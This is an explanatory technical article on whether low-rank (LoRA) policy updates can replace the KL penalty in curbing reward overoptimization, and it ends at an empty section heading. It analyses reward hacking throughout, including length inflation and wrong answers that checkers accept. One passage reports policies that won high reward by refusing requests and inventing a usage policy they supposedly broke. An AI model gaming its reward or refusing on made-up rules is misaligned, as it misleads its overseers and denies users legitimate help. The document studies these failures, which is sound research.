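# Does restricting the rank of policy updates curb reward overoptimization?

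## Overoptimization, the KL penalty and low-rank updates explained

After its basic training on text, a language model can continue a passage but does not reliably give the kind of answer its developers want. Developers therefore train it further, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The score is usually an imperfect measure of quality, so with enough training it can keep rising while the responses get worse. This is called reward overoptimization, and the usual defence is a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a training method that most people use to save memory. Because it restricts the form that weight changes can take, some researchers think it provides much of the same protection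 with no added overhead.

### Policies, proxy rewards and gold rewards

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning began, usually after it had been trained on example answers to follow instructions.

The proxy reward is the number that training maximizes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. For mathematics or programming, it can come from an automatic checker, which might compare the final answer with a known one. The gold reward is the quality that the proxy is meant to measure. Training never uses it, so researchers measure it separately, with human judges, a stronger model or a test that can't be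 exploited in the same way as the proxy.

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and trained policies against those proxies, which let them measure the gold score of any policy at any point. Gold reward rose at first, then fell while proxy reward kept rising. Overoptimization is this later stage. Reward hacking is a broader term for any gain in proxy reward that comes from a flaw in the proxy rather than from doing the task, whether or not gold reward has begun to fall.

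The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially response length, as the most common form of reward hacking. It starts with a mild bias in the data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets and found that always choosing the longer answer matched the recorded preference 56 to 63 percent of the time. Reward models trained on such data gave scores that tracked length closely, and the policies learned to write longer answers. On WebGPT, a dataset of questions that call for long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2 percent of the gain in proxy reward remained.

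Those policies still beat their starting point in simulated human preferences, so by that measure they were hacking the reward without yet overoptimizing it. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges may themselves have favored longer answers. Their runs used both LoRA at rank 16 and a KL penalty, and the policy's answers still grew longer. Without full fine-tuning runs for comparison, we can't tell whether the low rank reduced the effect.

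*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which quality did fall. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained against a reward model with a very light KL penalty. Its answers on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and its win rate dropped from 40.1 to 33.9 after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark scored without such a correction, it rose from 66.6 to 85.8. A finding of overoptimization therefore depends on how well gold reward is measured. The larger Qwen3-8B also doubled its answer length, but its corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose slightly, from 50.2 to 53.5.

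### KL divergence and the penalized objective

To penalize a policy for moving away from its reference one needs a measure of distance between two probability distributions. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = E[log policy(y | x) − log reference(y | x)], with responses y drawn from the policy.

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one short and one long, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If the trained policy gives the long one 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no general upper limit. It is 13.8 nats for a policy that always gives one response to which the reference assigned a probability of one in a million.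 KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions changes the result (to 0.51 nats in the two-answer example). The order used here gives the most weight to responses that the trained policy favours but the reference policy would rarely have produced. A policy's drift is its KL divergence from the reference policy.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so researchers estimate drift from samples. They generate responses with the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. Some report drift per response and others per token, so their figures are not directly comparable. A drift of 0.1 nats per token is 20 nats over a 200-token response.

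The penalized objective subtracts a multiple of the drift from the expected proxy reward:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(policy ‖ reference).

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on responses like the ones it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy close to such responses. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

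If training solved this objective perfectly, each response's probability would be its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, a response that scores one point higher than another becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to it than it was under the reference policy. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Because r is the proxy reward, a point earned by padding raises a response's probability exactly as much as a point earned by being right. The penalty discourages all movement away from the reference policy, whether or not the favored responses are flawed, so it relies on exploiting the proxy's flaws requiring more movement than making real improvements.

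With a fixed β, the policy drifts until further gains in reward no longer outweigh the added penalty, so β alone does not determine the amount of drift. Developers who want a particular amount can use a controller that raises β when drift exceeds a target and lowers it when drift falls short. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that the first work to apply RLHF to language models used such a controller, and that later practice moved to a small constant β. Several recent recipes, including those for the Chinese open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. Lambert links the change partly to automatic checkers, which he considers much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

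### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Most of the experiments on this question use one of three training algorithms.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates a batch of responses, and each response receives a reward. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO then makes choices with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To prevent large updates, it clips the ratio of a choice's new probability to its old one, so that once the ratio has moved by more than, say, 20 percent in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective. RLHF usually applies the KL penalty separately, by subtracting it from the reward at each token.

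PPO's clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the reference policy. A policy that takes many small steps can therefore satisfy the clip at every step and still end up far from the reference. Gao and colleagues point out that clipping does slow this drift, so a PPO run without a KL penalty is still somewhat restrained.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and so has one fewer large network to hold in memory. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments. Each response's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps the clipping but moves the KL term from the reward into the training loss, where a developer can turn it off by setting its coefficient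 β to zero. GRPO is common in training with automatic checkers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or fresh responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues took the optimal policy for the penalized objective and solved for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response equals β × log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)). DPO treats this expression as an implicit reward and trains the policy to give the preferred response the higher value. Because the reference policy is part of the loss, lowering β weakens its influence, but there is no separate penalty to remove. A trial of "LoRA without the penalty" therefore has a clear meaning only for PPO and GRPO.

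### What a low-rank update is

All three algorithms decide which responses should become more probable. None of them dictates which weights may change to bring that about. In full fine-tuning all of them may. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each original weight matrix W and to train a small addition to it:

W + (α/r) BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank r is 8, then A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. A reduces the layer's 4,096 input numbers to 8, and B maps those 8 to the 4,096 outputs. Throughout training, the change in the layer's output is a mixture of the 8 columns of B, in proportions determined by the 8 numbers from A. A rank-8 update can therefore change the output in only 8 independent directions. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the policy begins exactly at the reference.

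*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of trainable numbers LoRA uses for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the input and output sizes. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one in 256 of the full matrix's 16,777,216. Raising the rank increases the count, and at full rank in every matrix LoRA can express roughly anything that full fine-tuning can.

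The scaling factor α/r multiplies the whole update. Hu and colleagues observe that with Adam, the usual optimizer, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Dividing by r is meant to let settings carry over from one rank to another, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it makes the best learning rate approximately independent of rank. The scaling factor can confound experiments on overoptimization, because two runs at rank 8 can differ greatly in how strongly each training step moves the policy. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, set α to 64 at rank 8, a factor of 8. With α at 1, a factor of one eighth, the model's win rate was about 6 points lower.

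Rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix changes, but not the size of the change. The entries of A and B can grow arbitrarily large during training, so even a rank-1 update can be larger than the original matrix. Rank also doesn't determine the directions, which are learned during training. A model has dozens of layers, each with several matrices, and nonlinear steps in between, so many rank-8 changes together can alter its behaviour in complicated ways. Many LoRA runs also leave whole classes of matrices unchanged. Sun and colleagues, for example, adapted only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. If such a run drifts little, the frozen layers may be as much the reason as the low rank.

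Low-rank updates can also still learn a lot. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with GRPO on hard mathematics problems, and rank 1 reached 79.3 percent accuracy with 2.7 million trainable parameters. Rank 4 reached the same accuracy and rank 64 reached 73.1 percent, but at rank 128 training collapsed and accuracy fell to 4.7 percent. These figures come from a single random seed, and the rank at which training collapsed shifted with the batch size, so the collapse looks like instability under particular training settings and isn't evidence of overoptimization. If a rank-1 update has enough capacity to learn to solve hard mathematics problems, it presumably has enough to learn that long answers score well.

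### Three meanings of "curbs"

The claim that low rank curbs overoptimization can mean three different things.

Restricting rank could curb overoptimization by capping how far the policy can move from the reference, however long training continues. If gold reward peaks beyond that cap, the policy cannot overoptimize, and there is no need to work out when to stop training.

Curbing overoptimization can mean slowing the policy's drift from its starting point. In that case, the low-rank policy eventually drifts as far as a fully fine-tuned one and loses as much gold reward, but takes more training steps to do so. This is useful because it leaves a wider range of steps at which to stop training, though a lower learning rate might well do the same.

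Or it can mean a better frontier, which is the curve of gold reward reached at each amount of drift. A low-rank policy would then earn more gold reward than a fully fine-tuned one at the same drift. This is the most ambitious claim, because it implies that low rank changes what the policy learns as well as how quickly. The KL penalty did not improve the frontier in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, where it worked much like stopping early.

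A comparison at a fixed training step cannot separate the three possibilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that gold reward peaks at a drift of 10 nats. After 100 steps, a fully fine-tuned policy has drifted 30 nats and is well past the peak, while a LoRA policy has drifted 10 and gives visibly better answers. LoRA could have limited drift to 10 nats, or it could have only slowed drift to a third of the speed. If it only slowed drift, the LoRA policy will reach 30 nats by step 300 at a steady pace, and its answers will be just as bad. The fully fine-tuned policy would then have been equally good around step 33, and the experimenters stopped it too late. If they report only the quality of the answers and not the drift, a third possibility is that the LoRA policy also drifted 30 nats, but along a better frontier.

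This problem affects the first report that LoRA can replace the KL penalty, in which Sun and colleagues compared their models after 100 steps. They found that drift was still growing in every configuration, and they lacked the hardware to run the decisive comparison, full fine-tuning without a penalty. Telling the three meanings apart requires training both kinds of policy long enough to see whether drift levels off, and measuring gold reward and drift at many points during training.

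Even matched drift is not a perfect basis for comparison. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n responses. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar gain in reward, and they concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, for instance by changing its phrasing. If full fine-tuning produces more of this unrelated drift than LoRA does, LoRA will show a better frontier even though it exploits the proxy just as much. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward is a useful second check, and the two methods Gao and colleagues studied looked much more alike on that plot.

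## What a KL penalty does against overoptimization

Low-rank training can replace the KL penalty only if it curbs overoptimization at least as well. The penalty does less than its standard use in RLHF might suggest. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping, which the mathematics of the penalized objective partly explains. The same mathematics shows that a policy can stay very close to its reference and still gain almost nothing except proxy reward.

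### How gold reward rises and falls with drift

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. The proxies' training data came from 100,000 pairs of responses, in which the response with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. The researchers then trained a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and measured gold reward as the policy drifted. One formula described the resulting curves well:

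R(d) = d(a − b log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, on a scale where gold scores have a variance of one, and d is the square root of the drift. The constants a and b are fitted to the runs. A single value of a worked for every proxy size, while b shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fit, without deriving it from theory, and they note that it probably fails near zero drift, where its slope is infinite. The evidence is stronger for their best-of-n sampling formula, R(d) = d(a − bd), which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 and which then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

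To find the peak, take the slope of R(d), which is a − b log d − b, and set it to zero. This gives log d = a/b − 1, or

d = exp(a/b − 1).

At that point gold reward equals b × d. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. The peak is then at d = 2.72, a drift of 7.4 nats, where gold reward is 1.36. If training continues, gold reward falls back to its starting level at a drift of about 55 nats. With a better proxy, for which b is 0.4, the peak moves out to 20 nats and gold reward reaches 1.79. Reducing b by a fifth nearly triples the drift at which training should stop, so a developer can't assume that an amount of drift that was safe with one reward model will be safe with another.

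Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that learned to favor long answers will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy is not enough to cause the decline. Suppose that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then each additional point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of gold reward, so gold reward never declines.

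They also trained a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same proxies. It began with better answers than the smaller policy and improved less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same drift, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also similar. This is mild evidence against the idea that a policy with fewer parameters overoptimizes less. However, the comparison covers only two policy sizes, and LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters without making the policy itself smaller.

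### Why the penalty resembled early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several values of the KL penalty coefficient β. A larger β made gold reward level off sooner, at a lower drift. At any given drift, however, gold reward was the same with and without the penalty. A developer could therefore have reached the same combinations of drift and gold reward by training without the penalty and stopping at the right moment. Choosing β is no easier than choosing when to stop, because both require an estimate of gold reward.

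At equal drift, penalized policies had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no higher gold scores, so their training scores overstated their improvement. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the two procedures must have produced different policies that happened to have equal gold scores, and asked why. Gao and colleagues had no firm answer, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given drift and that "those extra steps do something weird", perhaps further exploiting the proxy. Any method that slows drift also adds steps, so if the guess is right, a slowly drifting LoRA policy might show the same surplus of proxy reward, which would make its training curve misleadingly good.

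The equivalence between a KL penalty and early stopping is less certain than its frequent citation suggests. Gao and colleagues warned that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they were less confident in it than in their other results. They had seen it recur in other environments, but had also seen settings where it did not hold. PPO's clipping also seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain. Different ways of constraining a policy may therefore have different effects, and experiments are needed to determine whether restricting rank acts like a KL penalty.

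More recent work with larger models has also found little benefit from the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters as proxies. When the proxies scored responses without reasoning first, policies trained with GRPO showed the familiar pattern of rising proxy reward and falling gold reward. They left out the KL penalty because adding it had not improved performance. A different penalty schedule may do better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one outperformed both a fixed and a declining β.

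Liu and colleagues also trained policies against proxies that reasoned before scoring. These policies earned very high gold reward by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. This trick worked on both the proxy and the gold judge, so a frontier plotted with that gold judge would show no overoptimization. Any comparison between LoRA and the KL penalty has the same weakness if the gold judge makes the same mistakes as the proxy.

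### The policy that the penalty aims for

The rule that the optimal policy multiplies reference probabilities by exp(r/β) has a short derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and ref(y) for the reference policy's. The task is to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y)),

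with the probabilities adding up to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximizing under a constraint, takes care of that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, log π(y) must equal log ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides yields

π(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

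where Z is the sum of ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior belief about good responses, which the reward then updates.

No other policy with the same drift has a higher proxy reward than the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. Such a policy would incur the same penalty and score higher on the objective, so the first policy would not be optimal. Gao and colleagues likewise observed that the penalty gave more proxy reward per nat. The argument doesn't apply to gold reward, and they saw no gain in it.

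Dividing the solution for one response by the solution for another removes Z:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [ref(y₁)/ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the odds between the responses are the same as under the reference policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for every β.

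This matters for automatic checkers, which typically give 1 to any answer they accept and 0 to the rest. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 30 percent of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy is correct 62 percent of the time and exploits the checker 21 percent of the time. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 75 and 25 percent. The ratio of correct answers to exploits stays at three to one for every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) concludes that hacking makes up exactly the same share of rewarded responses under the optimal policy as under the reference policy. The example contains reward hacking but no overoptimization, because accuracy rises as the penalty weakens. A stronger penalty would make the policy less accurate.

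When an exploit scores higher than a sound answer, β can determine which one the optimal policy favors. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the first is 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy. The optimal policy makes them equally likely at β = 0.132. If the lower-scoring response is the sound answer and the other is an exploit, a larger β favors the sound answer and a smaller β favors the exploit. In practice β is often far smaller. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of just 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times more likely than another that was equally likely under the reference policy. The penalty then hardly restrains the optimal policy. A policy trained with such a β probably stays sensible because of early stopping, since training ends long before it reaches the optimum.

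The penalty also does not correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a flawed proxy can do. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the damage to individual updates in which the proxy wrongly gives a bad response a positive advantage, so training makes that response more probable. At the start of training, the policy equals its reference, so the penalty is zero and does not counteract such an update. It does so only after the bad response has become more probable than it was under the reference.

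All of this assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately, but real policies use the same weights for every prompt. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing by training a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8 percent of the probability on accepted answers. Training reduced that share to 2.5 percent when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share ended at 16 percent, though with wide variation between runs, and at a learning rate three times higher it rose by 60 percentage points. Rewarding an answer on one problem raises its probability on all of them, and rejecting it lowers its probability on all of them. The difference between the two cases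 disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

Low rank restricts how the weights can change, which presumably alters how much training on one prompt affects the responses to others. This could affect the frontier. The theory of the KL penalty does not predict whether it would suppress exploits or spread them, because the penalized optimum does not depend on the weights.

### When small drift guarantees little

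Low drift, which developers often treat as a sign that a policy can't have gone far wrong, can be falsely reassuring. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Enormous errors are then rare, but a policy can still favor outputs that have them while incurring only a small KL penalty.

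The proof constructs a policy that exploits this by raising the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average reward. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average. If q is the probability that the reference policy exceeds the threshold, the drift is about (c/t) × log((c/t)/q). As t increases, the factor c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the drift goes to zero.

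Suppose q = 1/t³, a heavy tail, with t = 10,000 and c = 10. The new policy gives an extreme response once in a thousand times, compared with once in a trillion for the reference policy. Average proxy reward rises by at least about 10 points, with a drift of 0.02 nats. The other 999 responses in every thousand are as good as before, and if the extreme ones are worthless, gold reward has not improved. With a light tail, such as q = exp(−t), the same change would require a drift of about 10 nats.

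The formula for the penalized optimum also fails under a heavy tail, because Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), is then infinite for every β, and the objective has no best policy. A hard cap on drift does not solve the problem either, whether it comes from a penalty, a stopping rule or a low-rank update. If LoRA only keeps drift small, the theorem applies to it as well.

To see how likely this problem is in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one they found 1 percent of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03, whereas the exploit in the proof needs little divergence. They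 could not search all possible sequences, and rewards from other sources, such as financial returns, may well have heavy tails. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded, as it is for any checker that gives only 0 or 1.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then gold reward under the optimal policy grows without bound as β shrinks, so overoptimization would not occur. But Gao and colleagues did observe overoptimization, and the open reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that real errors depend on quality, and that the responses the proxy overrates most tend to be bad. They consider the reason an open question.

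### A penalty that weighs rare responses more heavily

KL divergence undercharges for the exploit in the proof because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

χ²(policy ‖ reference) = E[policy(y | x)/reference(y | x) − 1], with responses y drawn from the policy.

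In the heavy-tailed example, the extreme responses are a billion times more likely than before. The KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 21, which contributes 0.02 nats after weighting by one in a thousand. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, so it comes to about a million.

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the observation that people choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary behavior. They therefore require only that proxy and gold reward have a positive correlation ρ across the reference policy's responses. From this they prove a lower bound:

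gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. For a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.64 and a proxy gain of 0.7, the bound guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.275 if the correlation ρ is 0.8, but only about 0.01 if ρ is 0.5. A developer with a decent estimate of the correlation can use the bound to confirm that a policy has not become worse than its reference.

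In their RLHF experiment, the reference policy had a median gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL-penalized runs, so it is weak evidence for preferring chi-squared. The drop without a penalty is much larger, but it doesn't contradict the early-stopping result, since an unpenalized run stopped at its peak might have done just as well.

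The choice of what to compare mattered more in tasks with many successive actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, training with a KL penalty on individual actions failed to improve on the reference policy because slightly smaller doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing differences in the situations the policy reached worked much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot giving a single response, but for agents that take many steps, drift in individual actions is a poor guide to harm.

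### How much drift a proxy can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved gold reward, but they could not identify a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, who note that other researchers have since seen the same rise and fall with DPO, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K the largest drift the policy may have, in nats. The best achievable gain in gold reward then grows roughly in proportion to

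√(min(log M, K)).

The argument treats training as selection among responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average, and always picking it adds at most log N nats of KL divergence. A divergence of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The data impose a separate limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of the compared responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy is choosing among about 2pM candidates, and the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies.

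With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1 percent, the data limit is 8.7 nats. Drift beyond that cannot raise the best achievable gold reward, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting K close to log(pM), though p is a stylized quantity that a developer would have to guess.

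The test of the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward. Log M explained 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the preference labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or the square root of M fit badly in every case, so the steeply diminishing return to data is better established than the exact formula.

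The experiments used best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, a drift of about 8 nats, and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the penalized optimum, without training any policies. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain, so the recommended K may be too strict for PPO or GRPO. The law also describes the height of the peak but doesn't predict how fast gold reward falls beyond it.

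A fixed rank still looks like an awkward substitute for a drift limit, because the useful amount of drift depends on the data used to train the proxy reward model, while rank is a property of the policy's update. A rank that kept drift near the point where true reward peaks for one reward model would restrict drift too much with a better one and too little with a worse one.

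## The case that low-rank updates do the work of a KL penalty

A KL penalty takes time and memory, because a developer has to keep the reference policy available and run every sampled response through it. People who use LoRA are often short of both, so they would benefit from dropping the penalty. Some researchers think they can, because a policy whose weights can change in only a few directions will stay near its reference anyway. Their experiments show fairly well that LoRA runs can go without the penalty. The experiments are less convincing on whether low rank is the reason, and they hardly test resistance to reward hacking.

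### LLaMA 7B without a penalty

Sun and colleagues used LoRA because they had only two A100 GPUs, and full fine-tuning with AlpacaFarm, an open platform for RLHF research, required eight. They ran PPO on LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, with AlpacaFarm's reference policy and reward model. Their adapters had rank 8 and changed only the attention matrices, which left about 0.2 percent of the model's weights trainable.

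Their main measure of gold reward was a win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. A pool of language models simulating human annotators chose the better answer for each instruction. They also measured factual precision by asking each policy for biographies of 183 people, splitting each biography into single claims, and computing the share that were true.

| Policy | Win rate | Factual precision | Claims per biography | Tokens per biography |
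|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% | 38.2% | 30.7 | 199 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

The win rates of 46.7 and 47.5 percent come from training with a "clamped" KL penalty. The usual estimate of drift is negative for any token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference, and clamping sets those values to zero.

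Removing the penalty raised the LoRA policy's win rate from 47.5 to 48.2 percent. Both figures are averages over three runs, with standard errors of 0.2 points or less, so the penalty did not improve the win rate. An ordinary KL penalty without clamping gave 46.7 percent.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is less controlled. Sun and colleagues could not run full fine-tuning themselves, so they evaluated the one checkpoint that AlpacaFarm had released. It scored 1.5 points below the unpenalized LoRA policy. That gap is smaller than the change in the same checkpoint's published win rate, from 46.6 to 49.25 percent, when AlpacaFarm updated its simulated annotators. This suggests that LoRA without a penalty did about as well as full fine-tuning with one.

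The best result in the study still came from a run with a penalty. That run penalized the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each of the two policies lies from the midpoint between them, and reached a win rate of 49.8 percent. LoRA had made the standard KL penalty unnecessary, but a different penalty still improved the result.

Sun and colleagues credit the frozen weights, including the feed-forward layers and the embeddings, so a rank-8 adapter on every layer could behave quite differently.

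### Factual precision

The factual precision results are probably the strongest evidence, because training did not target factual accuracy directly. AlpacaFarm's fully fine-tuned policy lost 5 points of precision relative to the reference policy, while the LoRA policies lost between 0.3 and 1.5.

Length is a confounder because the fully fine-tuned policy wrote the longest biographies, and longer biographies have to include lesser-known facts, where mistakes are more likely. But the unpenalized LoRA policy wrote nearly as much. Multiplying claims by precision gives roughly 13 true claims per biography for both policies, with 21 false ones for LoRA and 24 for full fine-tuning. Among the LoRA policies, precision changed by only about a point as biographies grew from 171 to 218 tokens, so another 30 tokens probably wouldn't lower it by 4 points.

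Something other than length therefore seems to be involved. It is unclear whether that is low rank, because there is only one fully fine-tuned checkpoint, and it comes from another group's training run. Precision could vary by several points between such checkpoints, and finding out would require repeated runs.

### Drift kept growing

By step 180, drift from the reference policy in the LoRA runs without a KL penalty was about six times the level under the standard penalty, and it was still rising. LoRA alone therefore did not keep the policy close to its reference as the penalty did. However, the penalty's extra restraint did not improve win rate at step 100.

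The likely explanation is that the policies had not yet drifted far enough for more drift to do harm. Sun and colleagues pooled checkpoints from several configurations and found the best win rates at a drift of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats over a 200-token response. Win rates fell at higher drift, while response length hardly changed. They recommended early stopping, so a developer who drops the KL penalty because of this study still has to decide when to stop training.

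Sun and colleagues also plotted proxy reward against the square root of drift. The relationship was roughly linear, as earlier work with full fine-tuning had found, until the square root passed 0.4 (a drift of 0.16 nats per token). Proxy reward was thus apparently still rising between 0.12 and 0.16 nats per token while win rates were already falling, which is overoptimization in policies with rank-8 adapters. This evidence is weak because the range is narrow and the inference combines two pooled plots, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rank 8 prevents overoptimization.

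To get past 0.16 nats per token, they reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the policy for moving away from its reference. Proxy reward then levelled off or fell. The adapters did not stop the policy from moving that far when training pushed it to. At least in this setup, if rank 8 limits drift at all, the limit is above the point where quality starts to decline.

None of this rules out a better frontier, and the factual precision results would be consistent with one. But the study has no full fine-tuning runs with known drift for comparison.

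### Adding full fine-tuning without a penalty

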